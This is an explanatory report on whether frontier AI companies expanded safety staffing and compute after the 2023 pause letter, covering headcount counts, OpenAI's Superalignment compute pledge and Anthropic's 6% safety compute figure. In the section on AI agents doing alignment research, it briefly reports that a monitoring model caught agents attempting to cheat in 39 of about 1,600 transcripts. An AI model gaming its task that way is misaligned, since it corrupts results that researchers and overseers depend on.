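# Did frontier AI companies increase safety work after calls for a pause? Evidence on staffing, spending and team structure

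## The calls for a pause and what would count as an increase in safety work

Frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some of the companies' own employees have urged them to pause or slow that training, because they fear that AI is becoming powerful faster than anyone is learning to make it safe. The first prominent request was an open letter in March 2023, known here as the pause letter. The companies did not stop, but they could still respond by putting more people, computing power and money into preventing harm while they continued training. Whether they did so, and whether the calls for a pause had anything to do with it, depends partly on what counts as safety work and what counts as an increase.

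### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. AI research in general could continue.

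Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories did not help draft it. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and FLI counted 27,565 signatures by May 5. A few early names were false because the text leaked before FLI was ready to verify signers. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but nobody who then ran OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or Meta. Musk announced his own frontier AI company, xAI, that July.

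One sentence of the letter bears directly on safety work, calling for AI research and development to be "refocused" on making the most advanced existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable" and, in general, more trustworthy. The letter gives no figure for the staff or money this would take, and no date. It mentions funding for technical safety research as a task for governments. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for policymakers, proposed that if governments set up national AI labs, at least 25% of the labs' resources should go to technical safety projects. That figure does not apply to company budgets. The letter itself set no target for safety resources that a company could meet or miss.

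No pause followed. Two months after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". After six months, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work on advanced AI as still moving ahead rapidly, though it credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable. After a year, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

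*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that almost none of the early signatories who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and one of them, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The students' 143 emails to early signatories brought 37 replies and 21 interviews, a small sample that they call biased. Still, it suggests that the letter may have achieved what its signatories wanted even without a pause. A shift of effort toward safety inside the companies would have been closer to what many of them had in mind.

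### The extinction statement and the one-third target

On May 30, 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). This time the heads of three frontier AI companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta did. The statement contains no request for a pause or for resources, so signing it committed nobody to hire or spend. But it put on record that three chief executives regarded the danger as serious, and executives who believe that might expand safety work without any outside pressure.

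In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". In the same paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, they asked governments to be ready to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared, but did not repeat the pause letter's call for an immediate pause. At least four of the paper's authors (Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the historian Yuval Noah Harari) had also signed that letter.

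The paper's target is a third of the research and development budget for safety and ethical use, though people often shorten this to "a third on safety". That budget excludes sales and the cost of serving customers, and the paper sets no deadline. Its list of research problems includes methods to reduce bias and to represent the values of many populations, alongside oversight, robustness, interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and tests for hazardous capabilities. The paper also describes the sum as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, which is loosely true at best, because a company could spend exactly a third on safety and twice as much on capabilities.

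A narrower version appeared the same month. Scientists from China and the West, including several who had co-written the October paper, met at Ditchley Park in England and issued a joint statement, which is included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development "on AI safety". Unlike the October paper, the statement did not mention ethical use, so a company with a large program on bias and a small one on loss of control would come closer to meeting the October request than this one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab divides its computing power, cites the one-third target alongside OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured. The two figures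 are hard to compare because the target is a share of a budget and the pledge is a share of computing power.

Calls to slow down have continued, including a letter from employees in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each would require well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

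### What belongs to safety work

Safety work means all paid work to reduce harm from AI models. Safety research is the part aimed at finding new ways to understand models, test them or make them behave as intended. Safeguards are the systems and staff that detect and block misuse of models in service, for example by refusing help with a biological weapon. Safety work also includes routine testing for dangerous abilities before a release and security to prevent model theft.

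Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a project AI safety research. They show that people in the field often speak and act as if safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue instead for a broad concept that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, because researchers should judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. That is a good reason to organize the field around a broad concept, but the concept is inconvenient for measuring safety work because it lets a company list more activities.

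The definition of safety work already affected the figures people were citing when the pause letter came out. In its April 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute cited an estimate that only about 100 full-time researchers worldwide were working to make AI safe and aligned with human intentions. According to a footnote, this is probably a lower bound, and another source gives a far higher number because it includes everyone affiliated with an organization that does some safety work, whatever their job. The institute also noted that leading companies had recently shrunk or abolished their "responsible AI" teams. If those teams count as safety staff, safety work at some companies was already shrinking in early 2023, and later hiring may only have offset the cuts. Under a definition limited to catastrophic risk, the cuts might not show up at all.

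*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. That leaves out research on correcting systems already in use and on making models harder to steal, which a company might reasonably list under safeguards and security. Of the 80 papers, 31 are about better use of human feedback in training. The best-known method in that group, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Someone who regards it as product development would exclude all 31 papers. That would be too harsh on some of them, such as experiments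 on how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, but this one decision about what counts as safety research would cut the total by 39%, to 49 papers.

Delaney and colleagues say that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research, and Gan makes a similar point about computing power. Under a broad definition, a company could therefore move the people who tune its chatbot's tone into a department labeled "safety" and report growth without hiring anyone. A very narrow definition would leave out the engineers who keep a misuse filter running, although they may prevent more harm this year than a theorist does. Figures from different years are comparable only if the definition stayed the same.

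### Three meanings of "increased"

Even with a fixed definition of safety work, "safety work increased" can mean that the absolute amount grew or that the safety share (safety resources divided by some stated total) rose. It can also mean that there was more safety work than there would have been without the calls for a pause (the counterfactual).

Suppose a company employs 500 people in 2023, 50 of them on safety, and 4,000 people three years later, 160 of them on safety. The number of safety staff has more than tripled, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10% to 4%. These figures are full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one safety employee.

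| Invented company | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 500 | 4,000 |
| Safety staff | 50 | 160 |
| Safety staff as a share of all employees | 10% | 4% |
| Research and engineering staff, including safety | 400 | 1,000 |
| Safety staff as a share of research and engineering staff | 12.5% | 16% |
| Safety researchers alone | 30 | 25 |

The company's safety staff has grown 3.2-fold, but its total staff has grown eightfold, so the share of employees who work on safety has dropped from 10% to 4%. The company would have needed 400 safety staff to keep the share at 10%. A spokesperson could correctly cite the larger safety staff to argue that safety work has increased, while a critic could correctly cite the smaller share to argue that it has decreased.

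Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the workforce matters more depends on how one thinks safety work reduces risk. If a useful finding protects every later model, then 160 people should achieve more than 50, regardless of the company's size. If the danger grows with the power of the models, safety work has to keep pace with the work on making them more powerful, and the share is the better guide. Gan builds the second view into his model, where the rate at which a lab learns about safety depends on the share of computing power it devotes to the subject. His scenario also shows why growth in the absolute amount proves little about a company's priorities. Total computing power doubles every six months in it, so a lab that holds its safety share at 5% also doubles its safety computing every six months.

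The safety share of staff depends on which total it is measured against. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Such hiring lowers the safety share of all employees even if the research and safety teams stay the same. In the table, safety staff grow as a share of researchers and engineers but shrink as a share of the whole company. The last row shows that the definition of safety work also matters, because most of the new safety staff run safeguards, tests and security, and the company has fewer safety researchers than before.

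These rows don't show how many safety staff the company would have had without the pause letter. Delaney and colleagues list commercial reasons for safety research, including reputation, regulation and the usefulness of some of the results, and add that reducing large-scale AI risks was among the founding motives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. If the company would have employed 160 safety staff anyway, the letter had no effect. If it would have employed 120, the letter added 40 people, even though the safety share fell. The letter could also have reduced safety work. The entrepreneur Reid Hoffman told Axios in 2023 that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their standing with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed, and a company that resents its critics may do less of what they ask.

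Nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he believed the companies had slowed down somewhat, but that it was "impossible to know" whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster. Evidence about the letter's effect therefore has to be indirect, drawn from the timing of decisions, comparisons and the reasons decision-makers give.

### Where the evidence comes from

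Evidence on the amount and share of safety work includes headcounts, job advertisements, computing power, budgets, grants, the creation and closure of teams, published research, and ratings by outside groups. Companies are the main source for most of it, and they choose what to release. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep safety research unpublished to avoid helping competitors or attackers, or just to avoid the trouble of writing a paper. Outside headcounts can be very approximate. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives what she calls "a rough estimate" that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

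Disclosure has not improved steadily since the letter either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Ratings also depend on companies for information. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for FLI's 2026 index, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. FLI also sent the companies a questionnaire to fill the gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned it, and xAI did not.

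## How many people work on safety

No frontier AI company publishes a regular count of its safety staff. The available figures come from outsiders' searches of public profiles, team pages and papers, from current and former employees, from job advertisements, and from occasional company remarks. Together they suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI employed several hundred safety staff in early 2026, probably less than a tenth of their combined workforce. Some safety teams have grown since 2023 and at least one group has shrunk. It is unknown whether the safety share of staff rose or fell over those years.

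### A search of public profiles

The broadest count of safety staff at the companies appeared in March 2026. Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, asked the companies for their own numbers, and when they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. According to her column, which Mint reprinted in full, the firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total. The count did not cover Meta.

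Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who align AI with human values, keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, not only safety researchers. The count included safety fellows on temporary contracts, people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays people to report flaws. Many bug bounty participants are not employees, so some of the 373 people counted may not belong in a calculation of the share of staff who work on safety.

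Undercounting is probably the larger error. A crawler cannot find employees who have no public profile, and it can classify a "member of technical staff" only if a paper, news story or personal page connects that person with safety. The method is likely to miss more safeguards and security staff than researchers, because people such as engineers who maintain misuse filters usually don't publish or give talks. Olson writes that the analysis probably left out some relevant people at each company.

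Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff is 3.4% of the 11,000 total. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true number would be 746, or 6.8%. For the share to reach 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed two out of every three of about 1,100 safety staff. An undercount that severe is possible, but after correcting for a moderate one, safety staff would still be a small minority.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give other figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people there have reducing AI risks as their day job. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's point is fair, because a researcher who trains models and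 spends a third of the week on their safety might not turn up in a search, but only the company can say how many such people it has.

### Figures from the companies

Two less precise figures came out in the following months. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups in court during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The groups totaled about 200 people, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). In July, Anthropic said it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported.

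These figures are hard to reconcile with Glass.ai's. "Hundreds" should mean at least 200, so Anthropic and OpenAI alone would have about 400 safety staff or more, which exceeds the 373 that Glass.ai found at four companies. If OpenAI had 200 of the 254 people Glass.ai found outside Anthropic, only 54 would remain for Google DeepMind and xAI together, though a single Google DeepMind safety team already had 30 to 50 people in 2024.

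Hiring between March and July could explain a little of the gap. More likely, Glass.ai missed people and the companies count more kinds of work as safety. Kolter's list includes the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations and handle OpenAI's preparedness framework (its rules for dangerous capabilities). It also includes the alignment team, the group that writes the specification for how models should behave, and teams that conduct investigations.

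Both statements also served each company's interests. The same testimony covered the closure of earlier OpenAI safety teams, and Kolter said other teams were doing some of the closed teams' research. Anthropic was explaining its recruitment to a reporter. A number given in court is probably more reliable than a phrase from a press office, but neither came with a definition or an earlier figure for comparison. The statements are most useful as a sign that Glass.ai's total is too low, perhaps by a factor of about two.

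### Counting from team pages and papers

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the whole AI safety field, which includes universities, nonprofits and government bodies as well as companies. In 2022 he estimated about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 doing technical research and 100 working on governance and other non-technical questions. By September 2025 his estimate was about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

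For the second estimate, he listed every organization he could find and looked at each one's team page, staff on LinkedIn and publications. He then chose a number, which he calls an intuitive guess. For companies such as Google DeepMind, he also used research agendas and papers to estimate how many people worked on them. This method works well for a nonprofit with 12 names on its website, but much less well for a company with thousands of employees, many of whom publish nothing.

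Readers objected to the company figures in particular. One version of the 2025 list has 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind numbers were so small, and another believed that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly. He added that staff who work on safety only some of the time could raise the effective number significantly. Another critic pointed out that many people do safety work at organizations that never call it that.

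The list also overcounts in places. It credits one university research center with 25 people, but a member of the center thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. It also included one organization twice. However, a reader who compared successive versions noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised the totals for past years, and suggested that the current total might also be 50% to 100% too low.

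The increase from 400 to 1,100 therefore reflects better coverage as well as growth. It is also little evidence of what the companies did, because their entries in the 2025 list add up to only 110 people, a tenth of the field. Even if they had employed no safety staff in 2022, more than four-fifths of the increase would have come from elsewhere.

McAleese also estimated that the number of technical staff grew 21% a year, but that rate cannot show whether a company expanded its safety team, because he gave each organization its 2025 size in every year since its founding. For example, he counted 15 people at OpenAI in every year from 2016. His curve rises when a new organization starts, but a company that had tripled its safety staff since 2023 would show no growth.

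### Accounts from inside the companies

Insiders' counts are narrower than outsiders' but more precise, because insiders know what their colleagues do, whatever their titles. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He said only about 16 remained that August. Those who left made up nearly half the group and included the two heads of Superalignment.

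Kokotajlo was giving round numbers and had left OpenAI four months earlier, though he still had friends there. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record but did not offer a different count. The numbers cover only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, and some people from Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar research. His account is good evidence that OpenAI lost much of its capacity for one kind of safety research in 2024, but it does not show that the total number of safety staff fell.

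Google DeepMind's main team working on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) reported in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August. Together, those rates mean the team grew by 90% in about 20 months.

A reader who asked how large the team was was told that anything "between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one draws the boundaries. That implies a team of about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. According to the same reply, the growth rates are based on one "specific but arbitrary" boundary, though other boundaries would probably give similar rates. The count excludes people working on present-day safety or on resistance to adversarial attacks.

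This is the clearest evidence that a frontier AI company enlarged a safety research team after the pause letter, but the growth rates don't show how many of the new members came from elsewhere in Google. Most of the growth also came while Google was expanding its AI work in general, so the team's share of research staff could have risen or fallen.

The team's next major summary, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, gives no figure for size or growth, but it does explain why such a figure would now mean less. In 2024 the safety team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. Since then, Shah and Farquhar write, that work has spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". The team also works more closely with the people who build Gemini, Google's main model, and has advised more than 70 outside research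 projects in two years. Counting only the team's members would miss most of the people now involved, but a broader count would include many who spend only a few hours a month on safety.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are public and dated, so researchers can collect them without a company's help, but they describe only the people a company wants to add. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that one advertisement may lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. A company may also advertise a job only to replace someone who left.

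In early March 2026, research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, according to Denain and Hutcheson, who do not separate safety from other research. A safety share of research openings would also leave out safeguards and security, where much of the recent hiring seems to be. In July 2026, Axios found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, in fields from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. The next month, the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind across safety, policy and security. Axios and 80,000 Hours probably used different criteria for which jobs to count, unless Anthropic had filled many of its misuse roles within weeks.

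Keyword searches of job advertisements can both undercount and overcount safety staff. One of the Anthropic openings was for an "Enforcement Analyst", which a search for "safety" in job titles would miss. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes OpenAI advertisements for communications staff that are full of safety language. One was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, who would help the public understand the effect of its safety efforts. A keyword search of the advertisements would count that person as safety staff, and a count by team might too, if it included everyone who works in investigations.

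### Why the counts do not add up to a trend

It is tempting to line up these numbers by date.

| Source of the count | Date | People included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2022 | The whole field, full time, with a focus on existential risk | About 400 |
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 16, down from about 30 |
| *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* | August 2024 | One team, without present-day safety | 30 to 50 |
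| McAleese | September 2025 | The whole field, with more organizations | About 1,100, of whom about 110 at four companies |
| Glass.ai, in Olson | March 2026 | Anyone with visible safety-related work at four companies | 373 |
| Kolter, in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* | 2026 | All of OpenAI's safety teams | About 200 |
| Anthropic, in Axios | July 2026 | Staff "dedicated to safety" | Hundreds |

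The table's counts define safety staff differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much a company's safety staff grew. For OpenAI, Kokotajlo's figure of 16 counts specialists in the long-term risks of AGI, while Kolter's figure of 200, from less than two years later, includes people working on guardrails, evaluations, model policy and investigations. For Anthropic, McAleese's figure of 40 is a guess at the number of full-time technical safety researchers, while Glass.ai's figure of 119, from six months later, includes security staff and temporary fellows. Anthropic may well have hired many safety staff in those six months, but the difference between the two numbers is not evidence of it.

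Measuring a trend would require counting safety staff at the same companies, using the same method, in 2023 and 2026. No published count appears to do this. McAleese comes closest. His corrected 2022 list had 10 researchers each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and his 2025 list had 30 and 15 technical staff, respectively. But he changed his methods between the two lists, and the later list predates 2026. The corrections also raised both 2022 figures from 5 to 10, so the correction for OpenAI was as large as its apparent growth over three years. Google DeepMind's growth rates are based on a consistent definition of who counts, but they cover a single team and end in August 2024.

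Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which researchers could use to track safety openings under a fixed definition. This would show the two companies' hiring plans, but not how many people work on safety there. Researchers could also reconstruct past staff numbers from the start and end dates people give on LinkedIn. Those numbers would have the same gaps as Glass.ai's, but if the gaps stayed about the same from year to year, the direction of change might be roughly right.

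Total staff numbers are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come out sporadically and that a newly reported number may be months old. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year, apparently 2023. Dividing a current safety count by a total from a few months earlier could therefore make a falling share look like a rising one.

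### When AI agents do some of the research

Headcount has always been a crude guide to what a safety team achieves. Olson cites as a sign of thin investment the fact that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. But this also shows that a single employee can shape the behavior of a model that millions of people use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are now making headcount an even less reliable guide.

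In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude did alignment research, the branch of safety research that tries to make models behave as intended. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules proposed methods that closed an average of 20%.

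The 28 people in the whole experiment had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Claude's best method for deception beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20%. Anthropic does not regard the result as a direct comparison, but takes it as support for a division of labor in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

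In a second test, more directly relevant to headcounts, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, equal to a week and a half of one employee's working time, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full production process, closed 72%.

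If agents can do this routinely, a full-time equivalent in 2026 does not represent the same amount of research as one in 2023. A company could keep its safety team at 50 people and multiply the number of experiments they run, or let the team shrink and still publish more. But the researchers who make models more capable also have agents. According to Epoch AI, usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If capabilities researchers get more out of their agents than safety teams do, safety's share of the work would fall even if its share of staff stayed the same.

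People are still needed for the work that Claude's experiment left out. The experiment covered failures that already had benchmarks, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have one. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents needed monitoring too, since a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Headcounts remain a reasonable measure of how many people are available to choose the problems and check the answers. Safety teams' computing power may be a better measure of the volume of research, because it determines how many agents they can run and how many models they can train.

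## How much computing power goes to safety

Another advantage of compute over headcount as a measure of safety work is that outsiders could check it, at least in principle. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

Companies have so far published little that can be checked. OpenAI made a numerical promise in 2023 and gave one cost figure in 2026, and Anthropic has described a single week of compute use. These figures make it nearly certain that Anthropic does more safety computing than it did in 2023. It remains unknown whether safety's share of compute has risen at any company.

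### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, just over three months after the pause letter, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years, but closed the team after ten months.

Six people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Fortune's AI editor that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders divided the company's chips among its teams in a budget they revisited every quarter, and Superalignment's allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings to start new projects, but the sources said that executives routinely refused Superalignment's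 requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

The sources were anonymous, and people who have lost an internal fight over resources may exaggerate how badly they were treated. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence after Altman's return. One said the team had been short of chips from the start. If that person is right, the boardroom dispute did not cause the shortage, and within weeks or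 months of the announcement OpenAI was giving the team less than it had led people to expect.

Superalignment published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. According to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A more exact number came out two years later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they found that Superalignment got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour. If a team has 2% of the chips and each does half as much work as the average chip, the team has about 1% of the computing power.

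After a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, the company replied in the summer of 2024 that it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company and that it was still upholding it.

The original announcement supports part of this. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", described the new team as its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI never strictly promised the whole 20% to Superalignment, but it also summarized the plan in one sentence that linked the new team to the 20%, and many people thought the team would get all of it. The 2024 reply to the senators used the broader term "AI safety", under which OpenAI could count many more activities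 toward the same 20%. These could include filters that stop today's chatbots from helping with crimes, which have little to do with controlling an AI smarter than its makers.

### What a fifth of the 2023 compute amounts to

Even if everyone agreed on which work counts, the pledge could mean very different amounts of compute. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth.

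To see how much these readings differ, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 produce 100 units of computing a year. Suppose that OpenAI's whole fleet of chips triples every year, producing 300 units in the second year, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. Tripling is close to the growth of the world's total AI chip capacity, which Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but OpenAI's fleet may have grown faster or slower.

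| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread evenly | 5 units (5% of the fleet) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 units |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 16 (0.6%) | 20 units |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock in every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 units |
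| A fifth of the current fleet in every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 units |

The promise covered 20% of the compute "secured to date" in 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the fleet every year. This rules out the last row, which shows what people tend to picture when they hear that a company has promised 20% of its compute to safety. That row is 40 times as much as the first. Slower growth would make the share decline less steeply, but even if the fleet only doubled each year, the promised compute, spread evenly over four years, would fall from 5% of the fleet in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth.

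"Secured" is also vague, because a company can secure chips by signing a contract for machines that will arrive a year later. If OpenAI counted such contracts, its 2023 stock was larger than what it was running at the time, and every figure in the first three rows should be higher.

On these numbers, the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is low, but less damning than it first looks. If the percentages refer to the 2023 stock, Superalignment received one or two units in its first year, compared with five under an even spread. That would fit the second row, in which most of the compute comes at the end. If they refer to a stock that had tripled by the spring of 2024, they equal 3% to 6% of the 2023 stock, which is about what an even spread requires.

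OpenAI also has until July 2027 to use the promised compute, so nobody could have shown in May 2024 that it had broken the literal promise. But Kahn's sources and Leike do show that OpenAI turned down compute requests from the team it had presented as its main effort on the problem, well before that team had received the promised amount. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI increased safety work after the pause letter.

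### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, was the first detailed account of how a frontier AI company divides its research compute. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of that work. Anthropic published the account to show what outsiders could monitor if the leading companies coordinated a slowdown, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for days earlier.

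The 6% is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, which excludes compute used to answer customers' requests. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would therefore be lower, unless the company also counted safety work outside R&D, such as filters that screen those requests. For example, if R&D used two-thirds of all compute, 6% of R&D compute would be 4% of the total.

Some research serves safety and capability equally. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic counted the compute for this research as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative. If 100 hours of chip time included 6 hours for projects that mainly serve safety, 5 for projects that serve both equally and 89 for projects that mainly serve capability, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6%. Counting the shared projects as safety would give 11%, and splitting them evenly would give 8.5%. Anthropic chose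 the rule that gives the lowest share, which makes the 6% more believable as a minimum but also means that a rival could report a higher share without doing any more for safety.

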